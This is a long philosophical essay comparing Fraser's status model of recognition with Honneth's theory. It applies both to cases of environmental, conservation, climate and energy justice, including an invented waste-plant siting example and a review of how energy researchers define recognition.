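When a minority seeks recognition for its own practices, Fraser applies the standard of parity twice. The claimants must show that the majority's norms, as institutions apply them, deny them parity with the majority. They must also show that the practice itself does not deny parity to some of the group's own members or to outsiders.

The claim for same-sex marriage passes Fraser's test fairly easily. When she published her essay in 2000, no country allowed same-sex marriage. Marriage laws treated heterosexual couples as normal and others as perverse, and entitlements such as health insurance often came with marriage, so the claim succeeds between groups. Allowing same-sex couples to marry also takes no standing away from heterosexuals. It could make the relationships of gay people who do not want to marry look less respectable, but that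 would be a reason to prefer a different remedy. Fraser suggests detaching such entitlements from marriage and attaching them to something like citizenship. She thinks either reform would in principle remove the injustice.

Female genital mutilation clearly fails Fraser's test of parity. Its defenders might be able to show that the majority looks down on their customs in general, but the practice denies women and girls parity in health and sexual pleasure. This does not settle how to stop it, and Fraser warns that top-down campaigns can make women unmarriageable without giving them another means of support.

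The French ban on Muslim headscarves in state schools is a harder case. Fraser thinks it easy to show that the ban denies Muslim girls parity, because no similar rule bars Christian crosses. This is too quick, since the French law of 2004 also forbids conspicuous crosses, although that burdens most Christians very little. Fraser also asks whether allowing the scarf would worsen women's subordination among Muslims. Supporters of the ban say that the scarf is a mark of subordination. Opponents reply that French Muslims themselves disagree about what it means, and that a state which treats it as simply patriarchal gives male supremacists sole authority to interpret Islam. Fraser finds the opponents more convincing, but her conclusion depends on how she interprets the scarf. Someone who interpreted it differently could apply the same standard and support the ban.

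A white supremacist group that demands esteem might also show that schools and broadcasters despise it and that this hampers its members. In her lecture, Fraser holds that devaluing racist identities is not unjust, because such identities consist partly in devaluing other people and rejecting parity. But she also says that creationists, who have no complaint when a research funder dismisses their beliefs as contrary to the point of scientific work, would have one if a hospital held those beliefs against them. By the same reasoning, a supremacist presumably keeps his claim to medical care.

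Zurn does not count this result as an advantage of the status model, since theories based on self-realisation can reject supremacists too, as Honneth's does. He thinks the model is strongest when the victims do not notice the injustice. For example, legal definitions of rape can subordinate women even when women generally see nothing wrong with them. Fraser's model could also apply to Hegel's maid, who believes she deserves her beatings. Law and custom gave the maid a lower standing than her master, and Fraser can say so without claiming to know how the maid regarded herself.

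### Why Fraser leaves psychology out

One of Fraser's reasons is that people disagree about what makes a good life. If misrecognition is wrong because it prevents healthy self-realisation, that judgement binds only people who share the same ideal of health, whereas Fraser thinks anyone willing to live with others on fair terms can accept participatory parity. She also does not want claims of justice to depend on a psychological theory that may be false. Finally, she sees dangers in locating misrecognition in people's minds. If it is damage to the victims' minds, it becomes easy to blame them for it, and if it is prejudice in other people's minds, curing it seems to require policing what they believe.

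Zurn agrees that the appeal to fair terms is an advantage, but he is not confident that people can settle every dispute without relying on some idea of a good life. His examples are disputes over single-sex schools and over what people owe future generations with regard to the environment. Deciding whether a symbol or a law demeans anyone also takes interpretation, as with the headscarf, so the status model is less objective than Fraser suggests.

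Fraser also has a political worry, that movements for recognition often freeze group identities, which she calls "reification". A movement that asks the public to respect its members' authentic identity has to say what that identity is. Members then come under pressure to conform, and anyone who criticises the group, for example over how it treats women, looks disloyal. The most powerful people in the group usually end up defining that identity. A planning agency that consults "the community" through one spokesman takes the same risk. On the status model, institutions have to recognise each member's standing as a full partner, so nobody needs to establish the group's true character.

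This is a good objection to a certain kind of identity politics, but it is much weaker against Honneth. Zurn argues that it applies only to theories of group authenticity. Honneth's claim that people need bodily safety and equal rights does not depend on what is distinctive about any group. The objection is stronger against Taylor, because he would let a government override some lesser individual rights to help a culture survive.

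Zurn himself objects that Fraser loses sight of harms that theories of recognition were meant to describe. He says demeaning attitudes can injure people even where institutions treat everyone equally. Fraser can answer part of this objection because her definition of institutions includes informal customs. The taxi drivers' behaviour therefore counts as misrecognition, although no law requires it.

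A harder case is someone who takes part as a peer and still suffers. Suppose the neighbours of a former landfill get a clean site and a fair hearing, and lenders and employers treat them like anyone else, but they are still ashamed of where they live. Fraser does not deny that such suffering is real, and she grants that the identity model offers insights into the psychological effects of racism and sexism. But if the shame does not keep anyone from participating, her theory does not count it as an injustice. This is a reasonable limit on what people can demand from institutions, but it is riskier as advice to researchers. Shame may be why people stop coming to meetings, and a researcher who never asks about it could miss that obstacle.

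### Affirmative and transformative remedies

In *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, Fraser (1995) distinguished two ways of correcting an injustice, and she returns to them in the lecture. An *affirmative* remedy changes the outcome but not the arrangements that produce it, while a *transformative* remedy changes those arrangements.

Fraser's main example of an affirmative remedy is welfare for the poor. The economy keeps producing poverty, so the state has to keep making transfers, and the recipients begin to look like people who always need special treatment. In the United States, Aid to Families with Dependent Children gave poor single mothers modest payments and exposed them to much public hostility. She argues that such programmes often "add the insult of misrecognition to the injury of deprivation". The hostility also affected policy, as "welfare reform" came to mean abolishing the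 entitlement rather than poverty.

Environmental policy involves similar choices. Yearly payments to a town that accepts an incinerator are affirmative, because companies keep producing waste and looking for poor places to burn it. The payments may also give the town a reputation as a place that takes money for other people's rubbish. A law that made manufacturers produce much less waste would be transformative.

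Ambitious reforms can still be affirmative. Fraser compares two feminist plans for the welfare state. "Universal Breadwinner" would provide day care and other services so that women could work full time like men. But services cannot take over all care. Women would probably still do most of what remained, and society would value it even less than before. "Caregiver Parity" would instead pay allowances to people who look after others at home. Most recipients would be women, who would move in and out of lower-paid jobs, and employers would probably discriminate against women who wanted better ones. Fraser argues that both plans hand out jobs or money without changing the division between earning and caring.

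The distinction does not show that transformative remedies are always better. People with contaminated wells need clean water before the chemical industry is reformed. Zurn observes that Fraser once recommended breaking down group categories as a general strategy, but now thinks the right remedy depends on the circumstances.

### Who decides whether people are peers

In her 2007 essay, Fraser says that citizens, not philosophers, should decide what parity requires in each case. They should do so through public debate, arguing about whether existing values prevent people from participating and whether a proposed change would help. But a debate is fair only if everyone can already take part as a peer. Citizens would therefore need parity to find out what parity requires, and the people who lack it are in the worst position to convince others that they lack it.

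Fraser raised this problem herself, in a footnote to the lecture. She accepted that her account is circular but denied that the circle is vicious, because people participate at two levels. They take part in social practices such as work and also in evaluating those practices, which she calls "metaparticipation". A woman whose employer underpays her can still join a public argument about pay. The distinction only partly solves the problem, since low pay and long hours may also keep her out of that argument.

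This circularity matters more in disputes like the one over headscarves, where the answer depends on whose interpretation is heard, than in obvious cases. If the law gives people no right to comment on a landfill, we can see that they lack an equal say over it without holding a perfectly fair debate.

*On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* examines Fraser's later replies. One is that people can step back from a debate and ask whether it is fair. Another is that excluded groups can form "counter-publics", where they find their own words for what happens to them, as feminists did with "date rape" and "sexual harassment". Fraser adds that deliberation only has to be "good enough" to reduce disparities somewhat, so that the next round is fairer and leads to better results.

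The article considers this too optimistic. Powerful people may not want to give up power, may fail to hear the complaint, or may lack the means to act on it. Counter-publics often have no influence over the bodies that make decisions. An unfair debate can lead to unfair results, which make the next debate even less fair.

The history of environmental justice partly supports both sides. The protesters in Warren County formed something like a counter-public, and the movement that followed eventually won Clinton's order, which looks like Fraser's gradual improvement. But the improvement was not secure, since Trump later revoked the order.

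The article proposes protecting the minimum conditions of fair debate more strongly than other rules, for example by requiring a supermajority to change them. These conditions might include a minimum wage, universal suffrage, and freedom from contempt severe enough to damage people's chances in life. Fraser and her supporters would still have to argue for full parity, since citizens might reasonably prefer another conception of justice, such as Rawls's, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst off. Such protection would be harder to remove than a presidential order, but the people with the power to enact it would be those whom the existing inequalities favour.

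## Whether unfair distribution is a form of misrecognition

Honneth and Fraser both think that capitalist societies distribute work and money unjustly, and both want large-scale redistribution. In the debate they published in 2003, they disagree about what kind of injustice this is. Honneth defends *recognition monism*, which holds that recognition is the fundamental moral category and that every injustice, including economic injustice, is ultimately a withholding of recognition. Fraser defends *perspectival dualism*, which holds that distribution and recognition are equally fundamental perspectives that apply to any social practice, and that neither reduces to the other.

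Fraser's motive was political as well as theoretical. In her Stanford lecture, she complained that some on the left dismissed identity politics as a distraction from the economy, while others dismissed economic equality as outmoded. Young replied in *Unruly Categories* that Fraser exaggerates this split, since there is little evidence that feminist or anti-racist activists generally ignore economic disadvantage. Young may well be right about the activists, but that does not settle whether economic injustice is a kind of misrecognition.

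### The two arguments

Honneth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Markets work only while people accept the rules behind them as legitimate, including property law, contracts and money itself.
2. Those rules, and the pay that goes with different kinds of work, rest on principles of recognition, namely equal legal respect and esteem for achievement.
3. The distribution of income and wealth therefore expresses how a society currently interprets those principles.
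4. People who protest against an unfair share are protesting against that interpretation.

He concludes that unfair distribution is a form of misrecognition. Fraser starts from her standard of participatory parity:

1. An arrangement is unjust if it denies people parity.
2. Cultural values can deny parity to people who have plenty of money.
3. Economic mechanisms can deny parity to people whom nobody looks down on.
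4. Correcting one kind of obstacle may therefore leave the other in place.

Fraser treats distribution and recognition as two perspectives on every practice, because every practice has both an economic and a cultural aspect. A welfare programme moves money, but it also conveys a view of single mothers. Hiding one's sexuality seems purely cultural, but it has material costs too. She therefore rejects "substantive dualism", the view that the economy raises only questions of distribution and culture only questions of recognition.

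### The banker and the laid-off worker

Fraser supports her argument with two examples. The first is a Black banker whom taxi drivers refuse to pick up. As Zurn explains, they refuse because American culture associates Black men with danger, not because of his class position, so a higher salary would not help.

The banker's case is a good counterexample to the view that a fair distribution of goods and legal rights is enough for justice. It doesn't count against Honneth's theory, because Honneth would also say that the drivers misrecognise the banker.

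The second example is a skilled white man who loses his factory job when the plant closes because of a speculative corporate merger. Nobody despises his trade, his race or his sex. Fraser attributes his loss to an economic system that exists to accumulate profit and in which people's standing has little influence. If she is right, someone can suffer an economic injustice without misrecognition, and recognition monism is false.

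The example assumes that the worker has suffered an injustice and not just bad luck. By Fraser's own standard, that depends on whether he can still take part in social life as a peer afterwards. He probably can if he has savings and good unemployment insurance and finds similar work within a month, but probably not if he loses his house.

Honneth could reply that the injustice lies in leaving the worker without support, whatever closed the factory. He thinks that people can use their legal freedoms only if they have "a minimum of economic resources", so a society that denies the worker this minimum fails to respect him as an equal citizen. The laid-off worker is therefore strong evidence against the claim that misrecognition *causes* every unfair distribution, but much weaker evidence against the claim that misrecognition is what makes every unfair distribution *wrong*.

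Fraser would probably say that this reply wins by definition. In her lecture she warns that one can always call recognition a good to be distributed, or say that every distribution expresses some pattern of recognition, but that neither statement solves anything, and both can hide conflicts between the two. This is a reasonable complaint if "misrecognition" becomes another word for injustice. But Fraser also explains the wrongness of poverty and of contempt by a single standard, and that standard concerns whether people can deal with one another as peers. On what makes unfair distribution wrong, the two are closer than their debate suggests. (Fraser also leaves open that someone might one day extend a theory of recognition to cover capitalism, although she thinks it unlikely.)

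### Whose work counts as an achievement

Honneth's case is strongest on pay. He argues that modern societies replaced inherited rank with an *achievement principle*, under which people should gain esteem for their individual accomplishments. The principle justifies unequal incomes, but people can also use it to criticise unearned wealth. Honneth thinks the definition of achievement has usually favoured people who already had power. Struggles over distribution that do not demand new social rights are, in words that Zurn quotes, "definitional conflicts over the legitimacy of the current application of the achievement principle".

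Honneth's main evidence comes from women's work. He points to the low esteem for housework and notes that paid jobs women have traditionally done tend to pay less. An occupation also loses status once people come to think of it as feminine, even though the tasks may not have changed, which suggests that pay depends partly on who does the work.

Honneth also points out that the labour movement wanted respect for workers' traditions and ways of life as well as higher wages. This is true, but it does not count against Fraser, who says the same. In her lecture she argues that demeaning ideas about the poor, such as the idea that they deserve what they get, can stop people from organising against poverty, so economic campaigns may need a politics of recognition to get started. She claims only that the economic structure is the ultimate cause of class injustice.

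Fraser replies that wages also depend on many things unrelated to esteem. Her list, which Zurn reproduces, includes the supply of and demand for labour, the balance of power between workers and employers, the cost of new technology, how easily firms can move abroad, the cost of credit, and exchange rates. Zurn adds the example of a company that can pay a programmer $120,000 in one country or $20,000 in another. Programmers lost their jobs to other countries even though they were highly esteemed when the jobs began to move. Persuading the public to value programmers more would not have helped, and stronger labour rights in one place might have led employers to leave sooner.

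These examples show that esteem alone does not determine wages. Honneth could reply that governments chose to let companies move jobs across borders, and that this choice expresses a judgement about whose interests matter. That is true, but he could say the same of almost any economic outcome, so it does not help anyone decide whether to change trade law, retrain programmers or leave things alone.

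Zurn thinks this difficulty runs through the whole theory. He notices that Honneth uses "determine" in two ways. Sometimes Honneth writes as if a society's scale of esteem dictates who gets what. At other times, especially in his last reply to Fraser, he says he never meant to explain how markets behave, only that economic change depends on people's tacit consent. Campaigners could use the first, stronger claim to decide what to attack, but it is false. The weaker claim is plausible, but it gives them little guidance and differs little from Fraser's view.

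This criticism seems right about Honneth's explanation of markets. It is weaker against his account of why unfair distribution is wrong, since a moral standard can be valid without predicting exchange rates.

### Whether the two theories can be combined

Smith, in *Recognition, Culture and Economy*, finds that Fraser wavers in a similar way. Fraser's official view is that the economy is one aspect of every practice, but she also describes it as a zone of markets in which people act strategically, with "a logic of its own" that interacts causally with culture. Smith objects that two things can follow separate logics and affect each other only if they are distinct, which brings back the separate spheres that Fraser rejected.

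The objection resembles one that Fraser and Honneth both made in the 1980s, when they criticised Habermas for separating an economy that runs on money and power from a social world that runs on shared norms. Fraser pointed out that families contain unpaid labour and strategic behaviour, and that employers rely on norms about gender. Smith thinks she later needed something like Habermas's division to show what was missing in Honneth. She could probably give up the stronger language without losing much. She only needs to claim that prices often change for reasons unrelated to anyone's standing, which can be true even if norms affect every market.

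Smith also doubts that economic and recognition injustices can be separated even in theory. He says that to know what an economy distributes, we have to look at what people do at work and how they treat one another there. He adds that the injuries of class include humiliation and shame as well as low pay. This shows that the two injustices usually occur together, but not that they are the same, since an employer could treat staff with perfect courtesy and still pay them too little to live on.

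But Smith also thinks Honneth overcorrects for theories that ignore norms, and so gives norms too much credit. Honneth presents the rise of the welfare state as an example of what moral reasons can achieve by persuading people. But governments have since cut welfare, even though the reasons for it are as good as ever, so something other than moral argument must have helped to create the welfare state. Smith thinks Honneth should instead ask whether markets undermine recognition by their nature or only under some conditions.

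Thompson's *Participatory parity and self-realisation* makes the most ambitious attempt at a synthesis, which he presents as a "hunch". He begins by noting that Fraser uses "recognition" in a restricted sense, to mean equality of status, while Honneth uses it in a general sense, to mean acknowledging the value of other people. Both may be right, because recognition plainly does not include redistribution in Fraser's sense but can in Honneth's.

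Thompson uses "recognition" in Honneth's sense and combines Honneth's three forms of it with three ways in which Fraser thinks societies order people: cultural, economic and, in her later work, political. This gives nine requirements. For love or care, for example, a society's culture has to value care work, its economy has to support it (perhaps through longer parental leave or a citizen's income), and its politics has to include discussions that respond to people's particular needs. He then proposes that participatory parity makes self-realisation possible.

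The table of nine requirements is useful because it shows that respect costs money and that higher pay may not bring esteem. The proposed link between Fraser's goal and Honneth's is less convincing. Fraser's standard of parity concerns adults, while Honneth thinks that self-confidence begins with the care an infant receives, so someone could enjoy parity all her adult life and still lack the self-confidence Honneth considers basic. The reverse also seems possible, since some people have developed their abilities and sense of worth in communities that the wider society excluded. Thompson also doesn't resolve the case of the laid-off worker. Whether a fair economy is part of recognition or only a condition for it remains a question of definition.

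Zurn suggests a more modest division of labour, in which Honneth would keep his account of how people experience injustice and why it is wrong, but take his explanation of capitalism from elsewhere. This is the better proposal. Honneth would have to give up the idea that the same concepts describe both a worker's sense of injury and its cause, but the case of the programmers suggests that he should give it up anyway.

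### A waste plant and 400 households

An invented case shows the practical difference. A city needs a waste plant and has two suitable sites, each with 400 households nearby. The land costs $2 million in Riverside, a poor neighbourhood, and $10 million in Hillcrest, a prosperous one. Because Riverside is cheaper, the city chooses it and offers each nearby household a single payment of $5,000, or $2 million in all. The city spends $4 million in total, $6 million less than the Hillcrest land would have cost.

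Suppose the plant will cost each Riverside household $12,000 over the years in medical bills, lost working days and reduced home value. Even after the payment, each household is $7,000 worse off, a total of $2.8 million for the neighbourhood. The city could afford to pay the full $12,000, because land and payments would then total $6.8 million, $3.2 million less than the land in Hillcrest.

On distribution, Fraser would ask whether the loss leaves people without the means to take part in social life as peers. A loss of $7,000 might do that to a family living on $28,000 a year, because it is a quarter of their income. Paying $12,000 would remove the loss but would not change the rule that sends waste plants to the cheapest land. A plant tends to make the surrounding land cheaper, so the city would probably choose Riverside again. The city could prevent this by leaving land prices out of the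 comparison, or by limiting how many such plants one neighbourhood has to take.

Fraser would have little to object to on grounds of recognition, because the city followed a rule about prices and nothing so far suggests that it ranks Riverside's residents below anyone else.

Honneth could immediately object that the city protects its residents according to their wealth, which is hard to reconcile with equal legal respect. The health risks are the same at both sites, but under this rule people can escape them by living where land is expensive. He might add a complaint about esteem if Riverside is poor because many of its residents are cleaners and carers whose work the city needs but pays badly. Paying $12,000 would cover the loss but answer neither complaint, since Hillcrest would keep a protection that Riverside had given up for money.

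The reason the land is cheap could also change these verdicts. If a steelworks closed and people moved away, Riverside is in much the same position as Fraser's laid-off worker. If banks refused for decades to lend to Black buyers there, the low price is itself a result of misrecognition, and compensation for the plant would not correct it. Honneth would find both histories unjust, but the second worse.

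It also matters whether the city applies its rule to everyone. Suppose that five years earlier the cheapest site was beside a golf course in Hillcrest, and officials dropped it after a few phone calls. Fraser would count that as good evidence that the city's institutions treat Riverside's residents as having lower standing, even if no official has ever said anything rude about them.

Suppose instead that residents can refuse. They get independent advice and vote, and 320 of the 400 households accept the plant for $12,000 each. This weakens Honneth's objection, because the city has treated residents as people who can judge for themselves. The objection keeps some force because 80 households voted against the plant, and some of the others may have agreed only because they needed the money. Fraser would share this worry about poverty. If better filters reduced the loss to $500 per household,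 even the original $5,000 would more than cover it, and any remaining complaint would be about how the city made the decision.

In most of these versions, Fraser and Honneth could support the same measures for different reasons: full compensation, a right to refuse, and a siting rule that ignores land prices. But someone who takes the strong version of Honneth's theory as a guide to causes might instead try to raise Riverside's reputation, perhaps through a public apology or a campaign about what its residents contribute. If the land is cheap because the steelworks closed, Riverside would still get the next plant even if the campaign succeeded completely. Honneth has disowned this version of his theory, but a campaigner who had read only his earlier statements could easily make this mistake.

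Fraser warns that welfare payments can stigmatise the people who receive them, and this also affects how the city should pay. The $12,000 carries that risk in Riverside if officials announce it as help for a deprived area. Under a law that compensates anyone who lives near a public facility, anywhere in the city, the city could pay the same amount with less risk of stigma.

Measures meant to improve people's standing can also cost them money. Fraser mentions campaigns against prostitution that aim to raise women's status but may reduce sex workers' incomes. In Riverside, making the neighbourhood a historic district might honour its residents and keep waste plants out, but it might also raise their rents. Fraser overstates her case when she claims that only perspectival dualism can describe such conflicts, since Honneth's principles can conflict too, as when rewarding achievement produces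 inequalities that violate equal respect. Still, a planner who has to ask about money and standing separately is more likely to notice that rents might rise.

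## How environmental justice took up recognition

Scholars of environmental justice have mostly followed Fraser in treating distribution and recognition as separate issues in the same dispute, and they have usually added fair decision-making as a third. They have found it harder to show that recognition identifies anything the other two would miss.

### Figueroa's two-sided account

In *Environmental Justice, Technoscience, and Transformation*, the philosopher Robert Figueroa (2010) calls his theory of environmental justice "bivalent" because he thinks environmental injustice is both distributive and cultural. He takes from Fraser a framework for examining any case in both ways. In distributive terms, an economic class suffers from an unequal share, the remedy is compensation, and the class difference should be eliminated. In recognition terms, a cultural group suffers from underrepresentation,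 the remedy is inclusion and respect, and the group's difference should be celebrated or questioned. The people living around the Warren County landfill were poor and mostly Black, so both descriptions apply to them.

Figueroa thinks theorists who consider only distribution mistake a symptom for the cause, since waste tends to go to communities that already have little political standing. That may often be true, but it makes recognition important only as an explanation of the unequal distribution. Someone could accept it and still hold that the unequal distribution is the only thing wrong.

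His idea of *environmental identity* separates the two more clearly. He defines it as "the amalgamation of cultural identities, ways of life, and self-perceptions" connected to a group's physical surroundings, and *environmental heritage* as that identity over time. A group can win compensation and a political voice and still lose the place through which it understood itself.

Figueroa's example is the Japanese city of Minamata, where the Chisso company dumped mercury into the sea. Decades later, many victims were still ill, and other residents looked down on them. According to Figueroa, Chisso maintained that compensation was enough. In the 1990s the prefectural government began a campaign of public apology, memorials and community projects, meant to make the victims participating citizens again. Figueroa admires the campaign but lists its failures. Officials held the memorial events on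 the landfill that contains the dredged mercury, despite many victims' objections. They also invited victims to the memorial's coffee house but did not let them work there because of their disabilities. Compensation could not have removed the stigma, and excluding victims from this work denied them what Fraser calls parity.

### Schlosberg's argument from what movements demand

Schlosberg (2004), in *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, started from what activists were asking for. He looked at protests against the World Trade Organization and other global economic institutions, campaigns for local control of food, and Indigenous movements. Activists in all three complained that poor people bore the burdens of economic growth while others got the benefits.

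The movements also complained about the loss of ways of life. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva pointed out that people in different regions of India cook with different oils, depending on what grows there. When a ban on local production pushed people towards imported soybean oil, she saw it as an attack on those regional cultures. The U'wa people in Colombia opposed oil drilling on their ancestral land, saying it would subdue their culture. Indigenous thinkers such as Glen Coulthard and Kyle Whyte have since questioned whether to look to states for recognition. Finally, the movements wanted a say in decisions. At the trade talks in Seattle in 1999, even Guyana's foreign minister complained that small countries were "totally marginalized".

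Schlosberg concludes that environmental justice has three parts: a fair distribution of risk, recognition of the people and cultures affected, and participation in the decisions. He describes these parts as overlapping, so much so among Indigenous groups that he could not find demands for participation distinct from demands for recognition.

Schlosberg's survey is good evidence that activists care about more than how benefits and burdens are distributed, but it is weaker evidence about what justice requires, because a movement can demand something it has no right to. Schlosberg also chose a few prominent campaigns as illustrations, so the survey cannot show that three categories are enough.

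He relies mainly on Young and Fraser for the theory of recognition. He takes from Fraser the status model and the view that misrecognition must be considered alongside distribution and participation. He mentions Honneth and Taylor chiefly for the psychological harm that contempt can do. *Categorizing experiences of misrecognition in energy contexts* (van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón, 2025) notes that he also takes one specific requirement from Honneth, that individuals "must be fully free of physical threats". This requirement belongs under love in Honneth's scheme.

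In his 2007 book, *Defining Environmental Justice*, Schlosberg added *capabilities*, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person values. In *Justice and conservation*, Martin, Coolsaet and colleagues (2016) explain that the concept appealed to environmental scholars because capabilities depend on both material goods and cultural respect, and so offer a way to link the two without Fraser's theory. If a company pollutes a river and pays the fishing village beside it the full value of the lost catch, the villagers keep their income but can no longer fish, teach their children to fish or live as a fishing village. Schlosberg later applied the idea to whole communities, and he also extends justice to non-human nature.

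The geographer David Harvey objected that a movement with so many local ideas of justice could not take on global economic power and needed a single universal programme. Schlosberg answers with a phrase from the political thinker Mary Parker Follett, "unity without uniformity". He recalls trade unions, environmental groups and organisations from developing countries marching together in Seattle, though they disagreed about both the causes of the problem and the solution. The march shows that such groups can oppose something together, but not that they could replace it, which is what Harvey doubted.

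### Conservation

Nature conservation is a good test for recognition because the people who run it usually mean well. In *Recognition and environmental justice*, Coolsaet and Néron (2020) observe that environmental policy always reflects some culture's idea of what is worth protecting. According to Martin and colleagues, the very influential "Yosemite model" treats nature as wilderness. This makes people who live in a forest seem like a threat to it, and their way of life seem morally inferior as well as inconvenient.

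Martin and colleagues compare four traditions of thought on recognition, which differ on where the harm of misrecognition lies. Followers of Hegel locate it in people's sense of their own worth, and Fraser locates it in their social status. Decolonial thinkers, many of them Latin American, attribute it to the continuing dominance of European ways of knowing. Capabilities theorists see it in the opportunities people lose.

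In Venezuela, the government created Canaima National Park on the ancestral territory of the Pemon people without consulting them. Park managers regarded the Pemon practice of burning savannah as a danger to soil and water. Researchers worked with the Pemon on the history of the landscape and combined what they learned with studies of fire behaviour and ancient vegetation. The results challenged the official account of how the landscape had changed. Policy has begun to shift towards managing fire with Pemon knowledge. Recognising that knowledge had a practical benefit, because officials who had dismissed the Pemon as fire-raisers also lacked information about fire.

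The case of the Twa in Rwanda is harsher. The Twa lived in the country's forests until late in the twentieth century, when strict protection forced them out. Many now have no land and do farm work for very low pay. Since the genocide, the state has banned ethnic labels, so the Twa are officially the "historically marginalised people of Rwanda". The ban's purpose is understandable, but it is an example of what Fraser calls saming, because it makes continuing discrimination harder to discuss. Martin and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake. A programme for "forest people" would misdescribe the Twa, because some feel strong ties to the forest while others have lived beside it all their lives and earned their living in quite different ways.

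Misrecognition in conservation also affects people who are not Indigenous. In the Dordogne, France, an association of organic farmers collects and breeds old local varieties of maize and other crops. Martin and colleagues report that French law let farmers exchange such seed only for experimental purposes, while plant variety rights protected commercial seed. The farmers wanted a fairer agricultural economy, but they also wanted officials to accept that farmers conserve biodiversity and know about plant breeding.

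### Formal and discursive misrecognition in climate policy

*Recognising Recognition in Climate Justice* (Benjaminsen, Svarstad and Shaw of Tordarroch, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of misrecognition. It is *formal* when laws and policies give people no rights that would protect their basic needs and livelihoods, and *discursive* when the leading accounts of a problem leave out the people affected or present them in ways that conflict with their own view of their situation. The paper takes Fraser's term *misframing*, which means wrongly excluding some people from those who may make claims of justice, and extends it from law to public narratives.

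They think the extension is necessary because Fraser concentrates on formal recognition by the state. This understates the scope of her theory, since her definition of institutions includes customs. But the distinction between formal and informal recognition is useful, because failures of each need different remedies.

Their clearest case comes from Tanzania. REDD is an international programme that pays for forest protection to keep carbon out of the atmosphere. Between 2010 and 2014, Norway funded a REDD project around a forest ridge that was home to 62,000 small farmers and herders in 21 villages. More than a quarter of them lived on less than a dollar a day. The project restricted grazing and firewood collection. It was supposed to compensate villagers with better farming methods and, in the long run, with money from carbon credits. The credits never came, because the project failed to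 get certified. An earlier study by two of the three authors found no good evidence for the claims about improved farming. The people who lost most were those living close to the forest, those with little or no land, and women, who gathered the firewood.

The formal failure was that the United Nations safeguards for such projects were vague and not binding. The discursive failure happened mostly in Norway, where the government and the conservation organisation running the project presented it as a success for both the climate and the villagers. Nearly all political parties and environmental organisations had supported REDD from the start, so hardly anyone in Norway had a reason to ask the villagers about the project.

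The Great Green Wall is a plan for a belt of trees 15 kilometres wide and 8,000 kilometres long, from Senegal to Djibouti. By 2020 only 4% of the planned area had trees. Senegal had done most of the work, much of it in the Ferlo region, where Fulani herders have grazed animals for centuries. Fenced plantations block the herders' routes, take grazing land and compete with their livestock for water. The lack of recognition is partly formal, because the state owns nearly all rural land and generally does not accept herders' customary claims to it. It is also discursive, because planners treated herding as an obstacle and the project's publicity barely mentions the herders. None of the eight state foresters in the central project area came from the region or was Fulani, and their superiors judged them by the number of trees they planted.

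The third case is much more open to dispute. Several researchers have argued that climate change contributed to the Syrian war because drought ruined farmers, who then moved to the cities, where unrest followed. Shaw of Tordarroch explained this argument to 79 displaced Syrians, most of them refugees in Turkey, and asked what they thought of it. Most agreed that there had been a drought, but none connected it with the war. They said that Syrians had revolted because they wanted freedom and democracy, and some found the climate explanation offensive. The three main studies behind the argument contained only one quotation from a Syrian, taken from a newspaper column. Peter Gleick, a water researcher who supports the argument, replied to critics that interviews with displaced Syrians were "interesting, but have no validity scientifically".

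Gleick's remark looks like misrecognition because it dismisses a whole group of witnesses before anyone has heard them. But the climate explanation could be true even if every participant rejected it. People who took part in a revolt know more about why they joined than about whether a drought made revolt more likely across the country. Under Benjaminsen and colleagues' definition, an account counts as recognition only if it fits the affected people's sense of justice. That is too demanding, because it would make an accurate but unwelcome finding an injustice. Requiring researchers to look for participants' testimony and weigh it seriously would be enough.

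The case also raises the problem of feelings that came up with Honneth. Benjaminsen and colleagues write that the Syrians felt persistently misrecognised, but also that they were "largely unaware" of the misrecognition. Perhaps the participants had long felt ignored and learned of this example in the interview. On Fraser's account, their feelings would not settle the matter. She would need evidence that the climate explanation keeps Syrians from taking part in something as peers, such as debates about their country's future.

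### What energy researchers mean by recognition

By 2022 the three-part scheme of distribution, procedure and recognition had become standard in research on energy justice. To find out what researchers meant by recognition, Van Uffelen searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles in English, published after 2012, that named energy justice as a topic and contained the word "recognition". She found 285 papers, removed those that used the word only in passing, and recorded how each of the remaining 196 defined recognition justice and applied it to its own case.

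She found ten definitions and thirteen interpretations. The table groups them by starting point. Many papers used more than one, so the columns add up to more than 196.

| Starting point | Papers defining recognition this way | Papers applying it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups are affected or vulnerable | 78 | 40 |
| Laws and rights | 39 | 51 |
| Decision-making procedures | 120 | 116 |
| Culture and status | 71 | 53 |
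| Something else | none | 71 |

Papers often defined recognition one way and applied it another. Of the 64 papers that gave Fraser's definition, only 25 applied it, while 37 applied recognition as a matter of decision-making procedures. Van Uffelen suspects that authors read "participatory parity" as participation in decisions, when Fraser means something much broader. Overall, 75 papers treated recognition as inclusion in procedures, the most common interpretation, and 42 treated it as fair distribution. Another 25 used the word in its everyday sense of noticing that a problem exists. Twelve papers repeated the requirement of freedom from physical threats, but none applied it. Only one paper cited Honneth's conception.

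Deciding whether a paper "applies" a definition takes judgement, so another reader might get somewhat different numbers, but the gap between 64 and 25 is too large to come from coding alone. The review also covers only energy research.

Wood (2023) argues in *Problematising energy justice* that this happened because the researchers who brought the three-part scheme into energy studies cited Schlosberg at first but lost his account of how the parts affect one another. One influential version turned the parts into a sequence of questions: what is the concern (distribution), whom does it affect (recognition), and how can it be fixed (procedure). Researchers who follow that sequence will find only distributive injustices, and recognition becomes a list of the people who suffer them. This fits the review, in which 54 papers defined recognition by asking who is affected.

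### Love, law and status order

Van Uffelen proposes that recognition justice concerns the adequate recognition of all actors through love, law and status order. She takes love and law from Honneth but replaces his third form, esteem, with Fraser's status order, because Honneth mostly discusses how societies value people's work, while Fraser's idea also covers matters such as race. Researchers can then judge a case by Honneth's standard of undamaged relations to self or by Fraser's standard of participatory parity.

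The definition is useful when someone says vaguely that a policy process misrecognised them. Van Uffelen points out that the complaint could be about law, if they had no legal right to take part, or about status, if they took part but officials discounted what they said. A right to attend would solve only the first problem.

It works less well for the villagers in Tanzania. Their lack of enforceable rights belongs under law, and their absence from Norwegian accounts of the project belongs under status order, but it is hard to see what belongs under love. Including the loss of firewood because it strains families, as van Uffelen argues high energy prices do, would make almost any material loss count as misrecognition. Yet she criticised other researchers for confusing recognition with distribution.

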